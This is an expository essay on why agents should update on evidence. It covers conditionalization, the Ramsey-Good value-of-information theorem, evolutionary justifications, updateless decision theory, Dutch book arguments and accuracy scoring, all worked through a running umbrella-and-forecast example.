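# Why update on evidence? Rational and evolutionary justifications, and the case for updateless choice

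## Evidence, updating and the two kinds of justification

Updating is the change an agent makes in its probabilities when it learns something. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most philosophers and economists who represent beliefs as probabilities accept one rule for updating, and most assume that the agent will then act on the new probabilities. Why an agent should do either is less settled than textbook practice suggests. Some writers hold that an agent that failed to update would be irrational whatever its circumstances. Others hold that updating benefits an agent because of how natural selection or earlier learning formed it. A smaller group, writing mostly since 2009, argues that in certain situations an agent does better to act as it would have planned to before it received the evidence.

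### A walk to the shops

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, illustrates the standard theory with someone who has to walk to the shops and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Call her Ada, and suppose her prior for rain is 0.4. A prior is a credence (a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1) held before a given piece of evidence arrives. Suppose also that a dry walk is worth 10 to her without an umbrella and 8 with one, while a wet walk is worth 0 without an umbrella and 6 with one. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her credence that she will get that outcome. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 and leaving it has one of 6.0, so without further evidence she takes it.

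Ada can now consult a weather forecast. In a hundred days like this one, she expects rain on forty, and she expects the forecasters to predict rain on thirty of those forty and on ten of the sixty dry days. The usual rule for revising her credence is conditionalization. On learning E and nothing more, she sets her new probability of H to her old probability of H given E, which is P(H and E) / P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule as a procedure in which the agent drops to zero every possibility incompatible with the evidence, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. If the forecast is for rain, the remaining possibilities are rain with a forecast of rain (0.3) and a dry day with a forecast of rain (0.1), and rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio stays at three to one, which seems right, since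 the forecast is equally compatible with both and gives her no ground for favouring either. If the forecast is for dry weather, her credence in rain falls to 1/6.

With 0.75 she takes the umbrella (6.5 against 2.5). With 1/6 she leaves it (8.33 against 7.67).

Ada could also have decided the night before by choosing a policy, which is a function that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She has four policies to choose from and can evaluate each one ex ante, before the evidence arrives.

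| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 7.2 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 6.0 |
| Take it only if the forecast is for rain | 7.6 |
| Take it only if the forecast is for dry weather | 5.6 |

The best policy prescribes, for each forecast, the very act she would choose ex post by conditionalizing and then maximizing expected utility. This is no accident of the numbers. The expected utility of a policy π is

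EU(π) = Σ_E P(E) × Σ_w P(w | E) × u(π(E), w),

where E runs over the possible observations, w over the possible states of the world, and u(π(E), w) is the utility of the prescribed act in that state. Each observation contributes its own term, and the only part of the policy that appears in that term is the act prescribed for that observation. Ada can therefore maximize the terms one by one, and maximizing a single term is the same as choosing by the updated probabilities. The argument needs one assumption that is easy to overlook: neither the chance of a given forecast nor what follows it depends on what Ada would have done after a different one.

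### Seeking, revising, acting

It helps to separate three questions about Ada that writers on the subject often run together.

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus that of choosing without learning it. For Ada, the value of the forecast is 7.6 − 7.2 = 0.4, so she should look at it if the disutility of looking is less than that. Pettigrew sees the real contribution of the early work in this way of valuing evidence, where the value of a set of credences in a given state of the world is the utility of the option it would lead the agent to pick. A well-known theorem adds that evidence never lowers expected utility if gathering it has no disutility. But the calculation of 7.6 assumes that Ada would conditionalize and then act on the result. As Okasha (2012) remarks in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, the theorem no longer holds if other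 ways of updating are allowed.

Her credences ought to be coherent (never negative, additive, and summing to 1), but that does not settle how they should change. A credence in rain of 0.4 before breakfast is coherent, and so is a credence of 0.1 after a forecast of rain. Something further has to connect the two, and philosophers still disagree about what it is. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) objects that conditionalization is rigid, because it raises the probability of the evidence E to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged. People who learn that E is true sometimes also change their minds about how it came to be true, and he develops a more general rule for such cases.

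The last question is whether Ada should act on her updated credence of 0.75. Most arguments for conditionalization assume that she should. Peter Brown in 1976 and Patrick Maher in 1992 argued that an agent who wants to maximize expected utility under its prior should plan to conditionalize. Both assumed that the agent would then maximize expected utility under its updated credences. Okasha points out that this leaves a logical gap, because a different updating rule, paired with a different rule for choosing, might yield higher expected utility under the same prior. The decomposition above closes the gap for decisions like Ada's, but the gap can remain for others.

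### Two kinds of justification

One way to defend updating is to derive it from constraints that bind any rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main arguments of this kind. The first is that an agent who plans to revise its credences other than by conditionalizing will accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. The second is that such an agent can expect its credences to be less accurate. Neither argument depends on where the prior came from. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, and on their view an agent with bizarre starting opinions has the same duty to conditionalize as a well-informed one.

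The other defence is that updating is good because of the agent's history: natural selection, or the agent's own past learning, fitted its prior and its responses to the world. Okasha asks whether evolutionary optimality requires Bayesian updating, and sets aside whether rationality does. In his model the probabilities are the actual frequencies of events in the animal's surroundings, and the payoffs are numbers of offspring. An animal whose foraging ground contains one good patch of food for every two bad ones may behave as if it had a prior of 1/3 that the next patch is good. It may have inherited this disposition, or learned it from experience if the environment changes too fast for inheritance to keep up. The animal need not have any probabilities in its head, since a simple reflex can produce the same behaviour.

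Whether updating helps Ada depends on how well her prior fits the world. Suppose she moves to a much drier region, where it rains on four days in a hundred, and guesses the chance of rain at 0.2. The forecasters are as good as before. They predict three rainy days in four and wrongly predict rain on one dry day in six. If Ada never looks at a forecast, her credence of 0.2 leads her to leave the umbrella at home, and she averages 9.6. If she looks, a forecast of rain raises her credence to about 0.53 and she takes the umbrella. She does this on nineteen days in a hundred, sixteen of them dry, and her average drops to 9.46. Judged by her own prior, the evidence was worth having, and a defender of the rational kind of justification will find no fault in how she updated. On the historical view, she has lost the fit between prior and world that made updating beneficial, and she regains it only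 as experience corrects her prior.

The historical defence needs more than a proof that updating is optimal, because an optimal trait may not have evolved. Okasha also assumes that risk is independent, meaning that each member of the population faces it separately, as when one animal meets a snake and its neighbour does not. When risk is shared, as in a harsh winter that strikes all members at once, the policy with the most expected offspring may not be the one that spreads. He concludes that his case for updating is not conclusive.

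### Updateless choice

An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. The agent may also have updated probabilities, but it does not choose by maximizing expected utility under them.

The family of theories that make this the rule is called updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai described an algorithm that takes in everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns the output with the best expected results across all the worlds the agent cares about. The algorithm never sets the probability of excluded possibilities to zero and rescales the rest. Worlds that the choice doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison. In many situations the outcome is the same as if the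 agent had updated. In Dai's example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and the agent states a probability of red before each draw. The agent gets the best average score (the logarithm of the probability given to the colour that comes up) by always stating the share of red among the remaining balls. After one red ball it therefore states 4/9, the same probability it would reach by conditionalization.

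For Ada, too, updateless choice and updating lead to the same actions. They can differ when her assumption fails, either because the policy affects which observation arrives or because what follows one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page, gives the case of Alice, who announces that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose Alice loses 100 from a theft and would lose a further 300 by taking revenge. Bob can tell whether she is forgiving or vengeful, and steals with probability 0.5 if she is forgiving and 0.02 if she is vengeful. Ex ante, the forgiving policy has an expected loss of 50 and the vengeful one of 0.02 × 400 = 8. If Bob steals anyway, revenge gains Alice nothing and loses her 300, so she lets the theft go if she updates on it and maximizes from there, but hunts him down if she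 is updateless. Philosophers have built purer cases. The best known is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards an agent on one side of a coin toss only if the agent would have handed over money on the other.

In such cases, the two Alices can agree about every probability and still act differently, so whether to act on the updated probabilities becomes a real question.

An obvious reply is that Alice should have bound herself beforehand, for instance by a contract, and that her decision theory is not to blame if she couldn't. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory along these lines, arguing that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, that doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and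 that philosophers should reject it. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract, because it acts as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. But it is also hard to settle how far back those commitments should reach. Ada's 0.4 already reflects everything she had learned up to that morning, and Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, considers dating the commitments from about the time the agent came into existence.

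Alice has to choose between two properties that economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency means carrying out, after seeing the evidence, the plan one preferred before seeing it. Consequentialism, as decision theorists use the word, means choosing after the evidence without regard to what would have happened had the evidence been different. *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* (Galanis, 2021) describes it as the requirement that preferences after the evidence do not depend on "past actions, foregone payoffs or unrealized events". If Alice takes revenge, she is dynamically consistent but violates consequentialism, since her only reason for revenge lies in the thefts that did not take place. If she lets the matter drop, she satisfies consequentialism but abandons her plan. This property is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of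 the same name, on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. A moral consequentialist could well adopt the vengeful policy because its expected results are better.

In ordinary decisions like Ada's, an expected-utility maximizer who conditionalizes has both properties. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". They observe that conditionalizing makes an expected-utility maximizer dynamically consistent and, conversely, that if a dynamically consistent agent adopts new probabilities in response to each possible piece of evidence, those must be the conditional probabilities. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from a set of weak axioms. This strand of the rational justification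 therefore starts from a preference for keeping to one's plans, the same preference that leads defenders of updateless choice to favor it.

### A short chronology

Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, worked out the value of evidence in a note that was not published until 1990. Janina Hosiasson independently proved the central result and published it in *Mind* in 1931, though later writers largely forgot her paper. David Blackwell extended the result for economists in 1951. Philosophers of science more often cite Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and I. J. Good's 1967 article, "On the Principle of Total Evidence".

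This work concerned whether to seek evidence and left the rule for responding to it largely unexamined. Also in 1967, Ian Hacking observed that an agent whose credences obey the probability calculus at every moment need not update them by conditionalization. Defenders of the rule had to argue for it, and in 1973 Paul Teller published an argument based on betting losses.

Dai published his post in August 2009 and corrected a flaw in February 2010. In the original version, the agent picks the best act for each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with what it would do after other observations. In the later version, it chooses a whole policy at once. Okasha posted his evolutionary argument to an online archive in December 2012, and *Philosophy of Science* published it in 2013. He knew of no earlier attempt to derive Bayesian updating from evolutionary principles. He cites nothing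 on updateless choice, although he too starts by ranking whole policies by their expected payoff before any signal arrives.

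## The theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility

Suppose Ada buys a bigger umbrella. It keeps her completely dry but is a nuisance to carry, so a walk with it is worth 7 to her in any weather. A walk without it is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Her credence in rain is again 0.4. The forecasters have also improved, and she now expects them to be right nine times in ten, whether the day turns out rainy or dry.

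If she decides without the forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has one of 6, so she takes it. If she listens first, there is a 0.42 chance (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) that the forecast is for rain. Her credence in rain then rises to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, and she takes the umbrella. There is a 0.58 chance that the forecast is for dry weather, in which case her credence in rain falls to about 0.07 and she leaves the umbrella, with an expected utility of 9.31. Before she hears the forecast, listening and then choosing therefore has an expected utility of 0.42 × 7 + 0.58 × 9.31 = 8.34, which is 1.34 more than deciding without it.

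According to the Ramsey-Good theorem, the difference is never negative, whatever the numbers. This needs a proof because true evidence can mislead, as Pettigrew points out. On four days in a hundred, Ada will hear a dry forecast, leave her umbrella behind and get soaked, which makes her 7 worse off than if she hadn't listened. On fifty-four days she will leave it behind in dry weather and be 3 better off. On the other forty-two she will take it whether or not she listens. Her expected gain is therefore 0.54 × 3 − 0.04 × 7 = 1.34.

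### The proof

Let *a* range over the available acts, *w* over the states of the world and *E* over the possible findings. Write V(a | E) for the expected utility of act *a* after the agent has conditionalized on *E*:

V(a | E) = Σ_w P(w | E) × u(a, w).

1. The prior probability of a state is the average of its possible later probabilities, P(w) = Σ_E P(E) × P(w | E). The expected utility of an act under the prior is therefore Σ_E P(E) × V(a | E).
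2. An agent that chooses now picks one act for all findings, so it gets max_a Σ_E P(E) × V(a | E).
3. An agent that learns first can pick the best act for each finding, so it gets Σ_E P(E) × max_a V(a | E).
4. Let a\* be the act that is best under the prior. For every finding, max_a V(a | E) is at least V(a\* | E), because a\* is one of the acts over which the maximum runs. Multiply both sides by P(E) and add up over the findings. The left side becomes the quantity in line 3 and the right side the quantity in line 2, so learning first is at least as good.

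Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, compresses this into one comparison. Choosing now yields the maximum of an average, learning first yields the average of the maxima, and the former is never greater. Ada's numbers show it at a glance:

| | Forecast of rain (0.42) | Forecast of dry weather (0.58) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it | 1.43 | 9.31 | 6 |
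| Best act for each forecast | 7 | 9.31 | 8.34 |

The same result follows from comparing policies. An agent that chooses without evidence can follow only constant policies, which prescribe the same act whatever the finding. With evidence, it can also follow policies that vary with the finding, and adding policies can't lower the maximum expected utility. Pettigrew makes the related point that an agent that knows how it will respond to evidence in effect chooses a new option when it gathers that evidence. If that option was available all along, the evidence is worthless. Ada would gain nothing from the forecast if she could hire a porter to bring her an umbrella exactly when the forecasters predict rain.

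Another argument uses Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which you should prefer one option to another now if you would prefer it whether you learned that a proposition was true or that it was false. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property whether the Democrat or the Republican won the next election. Whichever forecast Ada hears, she will think the act she then chooses is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it. So she should prefer, in advance, to hear the forecast.

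### When the gain is positive

Learning first is strictly better if and only if some finding with positive probability would make the act a\* no longer optimal. If a\* stays optimal after every finding, the two sides in line 4 are equal term by term, so the gain is zero.

A forecast can therefore change Ada's credence and still have no value to her. Suppose the forecasters were right only 60 per cent of the time. A forecast of rain would raise her credence in rain to 0.5, and a forecast of dry weather would lower it to 0.31. She leaves the umbrella at home only when her credence is below 0.3, so she would take it after either forecast. The forecast begins to have value when its accuracy passes about 61 per cent.

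A graph of the expected utility of Ada's best act against her credence in rain shows why. The curve falls from 10 at a credence of 0 to 7 at a credence of 0.3, where she is indifferent, and is flat from there on. It is convex, meaning that the straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. The forecast moves Ada to one of two credences whose average is her present 0.4, so the expected utility of listening is the height at 0.4 of the straight line joining the points for those two credences. With the better forecasters, one point is on the sloping part of the curve and the other on the flat part, and the line is 1.34 above the curve at 0.4, which is her gain from listening. With the worse ones, both points are on the flat part and the gain is zero.

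Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found much the same picture in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey had headed "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". Ramsey's agent sets quantities that it can vary continuously, rather than choosing between two acts, and Ramsey argued that its curve is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. On his assumptions, any evidence that bears on the unknown proposition has positive value. Suppose Ada sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, with rain counting as 1 and dry weather as 0. Her best setting is her credence in rain, so every change of credence moves the dial. Even the 60 per cent forecast now helps her, since it lowers her expected loss from 0.240 to 0.231.

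### The assumptions

The proof rests on several assumptions, which Skyrms and Schwarz both take care to make explicit.

- The evidence costs nothing. Getting it uses up no money or time, and leaves the agent with the same acts to choose from.
- Its arrival does not alter the payoffs, so that u(a, w) is the same whether or not the agent has learned *E*. Someone who strikes a match to find out if it is dry has violated this assumption.
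- The possible findings form a partition. In every state of the world exactly one of them is true, and that is the one the agent learns.
- The agent is sure that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose an act that maximizes expected utility under its new credences.
- The states are independent of the acts, as in Savage's version of decision theory. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, adds that the decision to look must not itself be evidence about states that it does not cause.

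Free evidence can do harm when these assumptions fail, but some of them are stronger than the theorem needs. Ada still gains from a forecast that costs her less than 1.34. She also doesn't need to know in advance which decision she will face, as long as she conditionalizes on which one it is, as well as on the forecast, before she chooses. Pettigrew reports that the economist John Geanakoplos weakened the third assumption in 1989 by allowing findings to overlap, provided that they are true, any two that overlap are nested (one entails the other), and whoever learns a finding also learns that their evidence entails it.

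The theorem depends most on the fourth assumption, which can be read in two ways. Skyrms traces it to coherence, while Brown and Maher try to derive it.

### Skyrms: valuing knowledge as a matter of coherence

Skyrms argues that "coherence requires you to believe in the value of knowledge". His argument relies on a principle that he calls condition M and other philosophers call Reflection. On the supposition that your later probabilities will be given by a particular function, your present probabilities should agree with that function. If Ada supposes that tomorrow she will be 86 per cent confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 86 per cent confident now. It follows that her present credence must be the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities. This holds in the case of the better forecasters, where her present credence is 0.4 and 0.42 × 0.86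 + 0.58 × 0.07 is also 0.4, apart from rounding.

Using condition M and the convexity of the curve, Skyrms proves the theorem again without specifying what the agent learns. This matters because an agent can learn from experience without becoming certain of any proposition. Ada, for example, may glimpse the sky in poor light and only become more confident that it is cloudy. Paul Graves had shown that the theorem covers such changes, and Skyrms extends it to changes of mind that come from thinking alone.

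An agent satisfies condition M whenever it expects to conditionalize on a member of a partition. Skyrms also holds that condition M is necessary and sufficient for dynamic coherence when there are finitely many probability functions the agent might come to have. An agent is dynamically coherent if no bettor who knows no more than the agent does can be certain to win money from it by placing some bets today and others tomorrow. If he is right, such a bettor could exploit the probabilities of an agent that expected free learning to lower its expected utility.

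It is hard to say which changes of credence count as learning. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to destroy his belief that the rocks are dangerous. Supposing that he will later think the rocks safer does not make him think them safer now, so he sensibly arranges not to hear the song or, failing that, to be unable to act on it. Skyrms treats condition M as the mark of an experience that the agent regards as learning. Maher agrees but denies that violating the condition is irrational. Someone who expects to feel perfectly able to drive after ten drinks is right to discount that future opinion, and Maher argues that such a person need not accept the bets that would lead to a certain loss. His objection narrows Skyrms's slogan to the claim that an agent should expect no harm from any free change of credence that it already regards as learning, and may refuse other changes.

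### Brown and Maher: from the theorem to a rule for updating

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, turned the reasoning around, so that conditionalizing became the conclusion. Suppose that Ada must settle tonight on a rule for revising her credences. She knows that tomorrow she will choose whichever act maximizes expected utility under the revised ones. A rule R affects her payoffs only through the act it leads her to choose after each finding. Call that act a_R(E). Adopting the rule then has an expected utility of

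Σ_E P(E) × V(a_R(E) | E).

If the rule is conditionalization, a_R(E) is by definition an act that maximizes V(a | E) for every finding E. Each term is as large as it can be, so no other rule has a larger sum. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a version of the proof that allows the available acts to vary with the finding.

Other rules can sometimes do as well as conditionalizing. Suppose that Ada always moved only halfway from her prior to the credence she would reach by conditionalizing. After a dry forecast her credence in rain would be 0.23, which is still below 0.3, so she would act just as if she had conditionalized. If she moved only a quarter of the way, her credence would be 0.32, and she would carry the umbrella on every walk and lose the whole gain of 1.34. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, states that conditionalizing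 never has lower expected utility than another rule, and has higher expected utility for some sets of acts. If the two rules give rain different credences after some finding, one such set is accepting or declining a bet on rain, offered after that finding at a price between the two credences.

Ada's forecast also shows that Brown's argument has little to do with credences themselves. His formula evaluates policies, and conditionalizing does best because it leads an expected-utility maximizer to the best policy. An updateless agent that chose the same policy directly would also get 8.34. The argument therefore favours conditionalizing over other update rules for an agent that will act on its new credences, but it gives no reason to be that kind of agent.

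Maher's argument is more general, and its conclusion is more guarded. He imagines a bookie who lets you bet on a coin toss, paying you $1 if you are right and taking $2 if you are wrong. Your credence in heads is 1/2, so you decline. You could also take a harmless drug that will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, but you don't know which. After taking it you would bet, and by your current credence you would have an even chance of winning, so your expected loss is 50 cents. You should therefore refuse the drug. You distrust the opinions it would give you, and you can see that you should refuse it without thinking that distrust irrational.

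His theorem compares two acts. One might bring about a change of credence that violates Reflection, as taking the drug does. Any change that the other brings about satisfies it. Suppose that:

- the acts affect expected utility only through the later choices they lead to;
- the second act would teach the agent everything about the relevant states that the first would;
- neither act influences those states, or is evidence for anything that it has no tendency to cause.

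Then the second act has at least as much expected utility as the first. Maher counts learning only *E* and not conditionalizing on it as one way of bringing about a change that violates Reflection. So when other things are equal, as those conditions define it, an agent can always maximize expected utility without departing from conditionalization. Brown's proof covers only cases in which each finding would lead to one known set of credences, so it leaves out the drug, which could produce certainty of heads or of tails from the same evidence.

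It can still be rational to do something that you know will make you violate conditionalization. Suppose that you are 90 per cent confident that your acquaintance Persi knows how the coin will land, but you also know that he is so persuasive that talking to him would make you certain he was right. You would then be overconfident, which violates conditionalization. You should still talk to him, because the bet you would then make has an expected return of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, compared with nothing if you don't. It would be better still to hear him without becoming overconfident, but you don't have that option. Maher concludes that conditionalization is not a universal requirement of rationality. Brown can accept the case, since his result concerns an agent that is free to choose its rule.

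Pettigrew describes a recent theorem by Michael Nielsen that connects the value of evidence more tightly to conditionalization. The theorem concerns theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. If such a theory never assigns a negative value to learning which member of a finite partition is true, then the agent must conditionalize and the theory must be a certain kind of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about and disregards what they are merely evidence for. On this result, someone who accepts the Ramsey-Good theorem as a constraint on every decision must also accept conditionalization and a form of causal decision theory, which is a contested view about choice.

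### More information and less

The Ramsey-Good theorem compares some evidence with none. In 1931, Janina Hosiasson compared two sources of evidence and proved that, at the same price, a more detailed answer is never worth less than a coarser one. David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s extended the comparison to noisy sources. He called anything that yields a signal with probabilities that depend on the state of the world, such as a forecast, an experiment. One experiment ranks above another in Blackwell's ordering if someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the signals of the first. Ada's 90 per cent forecast ranks above the 60 per cent forecast because reversing the better forecast at random on three days in eight would turn it into the worse one.

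Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as high as another in this ranking if and only if it is at least as useful to every Bayesian who maximizes expected utility, in every decision. Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. For example, one forecaster might never miss a rainy day but raise some false alarms, while another misses some rainy days but never raises a false alarm. Ada may be better off with the first and her neighbour with the second.

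Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks whether an agent must be Bayesian to benefit from a better experiment in every decision. The paper considers rules that systematically distort beliefs, meaning that the agent's new credences are a fixed function of the Bayesian ones, and the function is the same for every experiment. For example, an agent might always move halfway from its prior to the Bayesian credence. A rule is Blackwell monotone if, in every decision, a higher-ranked experiment yields at least as much expected utility as a lower-ranked one. It is strictly Blackwell monotone if, in addition, whenever one experiment ranks strictly above another, it yields strictly more expected utility in some decision. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that systematically distort beliefs, only Bayes' law is strictly Blackwell monotone.

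This goes beyond what follows from comparing evidence with no evidence. Even by that weaker comparison, an agent that overreacts can do worse with evidence than without it. If Ada treated the 60 per cent forecast as infallible, she would leave her umbrella at home after every dry forecast and average 6.96, slightly less than the 7 she gets by ignoring it. As Whitmeyer notes, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 1997 and Luca Braghieri in 2023 showed that an agent that always moves only part of the way to the Bayesian credence never does worse with evidence than without it, though it may miss a chance to do better.

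Whitmeyer's example shows how a more informative experiment can lower the expected utility of an agent who underreacts to evidence. The agent has a credence of 1/2 that a project will succeed. Investing yields 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so investing is worthwhile when the credence exceeds 3/5. The agent always moves halfway from its prior to the Bayesian posterior. One experiment would bring a Bayesian to a credence of 0 or 3/4, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. After the good signal, the underreacting agent moves to 5/8 and invests, which gives it an expected utility of 5 from the experiment. A more informative experiment splits the good signal in two, so that a Bayesian would reach 0, 5/8 or 7/8 with equal probability. The middle signal brings the underreacting agent only to 9/16, so it doesn't invest when it should, and its expected utility drops to about 4.58. A Bayesian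 would have an expected utility of 5 with either experiment.

Two features of this result limit how far it supports updating. First, Whitmeyer lets the distorted credences choose the act but evaluates the act by the Bayesian ones, as a well-informed observer would. When he uses the distorted credences for both purposes, any affine distortion (one that preserves averages) is monotone, including moving halfway to the Bayesian credence. Second, the result is restricted to systematic distortions. Whitmeyer constructs a different rule that is strictly Blackwell monotone, under which the agent avoids extreme credences but does so less as the experiment becomes more informative. He defends the restriction by arguing that signals the agent did not receive should not affect its credences. This resembles consequentialism, but it concerns credences rather than acts. An updateless agent does not meet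 the conditions of the theorem, since it chooses a policy and need not maximize by its new credences. It still benefits from better experiments in the decisions Whitmeyer considers, because it could use the clearer signal to imitate any policy it could follow with the noisier one.

### Whose expectation?

Ada computed her gain of 1.34 from her own prior, which includes her opinion of the forecasters as well as her credence in rain. Her neighbour Bruno agrees that the chance of rain is 0.4 but is certain that the forecasters get the weather wrong nine times in ten, so he plans to take his umbrella when they predict dry weather and leave it at home when they predict rain. His credences are coherent and he conditionalizes without error. By his calculation the forecast is also worth exactly 1.34, because a source that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times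 in ten.

If Ada is correct about the forecasters, Bruno will average 4.66, whereas he would average 7 if he never listened to them. The theorem still holds for him, as it did for Ada when she misjudged the drier region, because both sides of the inequality use the agent's own prior. It therefore cannot show that the prior deserves trust. Okasha's evolutionary version uses actual frequencies instead of opinions, so the gain there is real. Because Bruno is certain about the forecasters' error rate, conditionalizing on more forecasts will never change his mind about it, and he will keep expecting 8.34 from each walk.

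## Arguments from coherence and accuracy

Brown judges a rule for revising credences by the acts it leads to, but a bad rule can go unnoticed in a particular decision, as it did when Ada moved only halfway to the conditional credence. In the betting argument Paul Teller published in 1973, a bookmaker chooses the decisions so that any planned departure from conditionalization loses the agent money. David Lewis had devised the argument, and his own version appeared in 1999. In more recent arguments, which don't involve money, the best way of revising credences is the one that brings them closest to the truth.

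### A Dutch book across two days

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that are certain to lose money together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that involves no updating. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet wins, so this person pays $105 to get $100. The example assumes that a credence of 0.75 makes $75 an acceptable price for the first bet.

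Lewis and Teller's argument uses bets made at different times. Suppose Ada is in a town with poor forecasters. Let E be the proposition that the evening forecast is for rain, and H the proposition that the next day is wet. Her credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in H given E is 0.6. If she hears a forecast of rain, she plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 in H instead of the 0.6 that conditionalizing would give. A bookmaker who knows her plan makes three offers.

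1. Before the forecast, he sells her a bet for $0.60 that pays $1 if H is true. If E turns out to be false, he calls the bet off and refunds the price. She finds this fair because her credence in H given E is 0.6.
2. He also sells her a bet for $0.05 that pays $0.10 if E is true. This is fair because her credence in E is 0.5.
3. If E is true, he buys back the first bet for $0.50. By then her credence in H is 0.5, so this is fair too.

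| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, and its resale | −0.60 + 0.50 = −0.10 | 0 |
| Bet on E | −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The weather makes no difference, because Ada no longer owns the bet on H when the next day comes. In general, she loses the difference between her conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence in E. If she had planned to move to 0.7, the bookmaker would have taken the other side, buying the bet from her at $0.60 and selling it back at $0.70. He needs to know her plan, but nothing about the weather that she doesn't know. If she had no plan for updating, he could not tell which side to take.

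Conditionalizing protects her against every scheme of this kind. Suppose she conditionalizes and accepts a bet only if its expected value is at least zero by her credences at the time. The bets she accepts before the forecast then have an expected value of at least zero under her prior, and so do her later bets, averaged over the possible forecasts. Together, the bets can't guarantee a loss, because their total expected value would then be negative.

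Inferring a fault in Ada's beliefs from her loss takes a further step, which Schwarz (2025) spells out for a similar case in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. An ideally rational agent who cared only about her net worth would not knowingly make avoidable trades that were guaranteed to reduce it. Ada did, so something must be wrong with her beliefs, her goals, or the way she chose on the basis of them. Wanting money is not incoherent, and each trade maximized expected utility when she made it, so the fault must be in her beliefs.

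One can resist the argument in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a person who refuses good bets because they hate the anxiety of gambling, so the prices they would accept don't reflect their credences. It also raises the worry that losing money is a practical misfortune and gives no distinctively epistemic reason to revise one's credences in a particular way. Maher would add that an agent who can foresee the third trade may decline the first. Some Bayesians answer the worry about practical reasons by treating the loss as a symptom. They think Ada's mistake is to give the same bet two values. She regards $0.60 as the fair price of a bet on H in the event of E, but plans to accept $0.50 for it in that same event.

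David Christensen's objection applies to this reading as well. Suppose Ada and her neighbour Bruno share a purse, and her credence in rain is 0.6 while his is 0.5. A bookmaker can sell Ada a $1 bet on rain for $0.60 and buy it back from Bruno for $0.50. The purse loses $0.10 whatever the weather, yet nobody would infer from their disagreement that either of them is irrational. Christensen argued that a disagreement between someone's earlier and later selves need be no more irrational than one between two people. In a version from 2000 that Schwarz relays, he asks why an agent's own previous credences should have a special role. If Ada knows what she and two equally sensible people used to think, why should she start from her own old opinion?

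The objection is stronger when the change of mind is unplanned. On the same evening, Ada has a conditional credence of 0.6 and a plan to move to 0.5, so the conflict is within one person at one time. If she had instead planned to conditionalize and then woken up with a credence of 0.5, there would be no such conflict on either day, and Christensen's comparison with two people would fit.

### Expected accuracy and accuracy dominance

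The accuracy arguments treat Ada's credence in rain as an estimate of a number that is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule s(c, v) assigns a penalty to a credence c when the true value is v. Someone whose credence is p expects the credence c to receive a penalty of

p × s(c, 1) + (1 − p) × s(c, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, this expected penalty is lowest at c = p, and strictly proper if no other c gives an equally low penalty.

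The most common example is the squared error (v − c)², which Ada already faced when she set a dial. Her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest exactly when c equals p. The plain distance between c and v isn't proper. With p = 0.6, the expected distance is 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1. By that measure, Ada would expect to become more accurate by making herself certain of rain, without having learned anything. Defenders of accuracy arguments rule out such measures because they think nobody with coherent credences should be able to expect to improve them by changing them for no reason.

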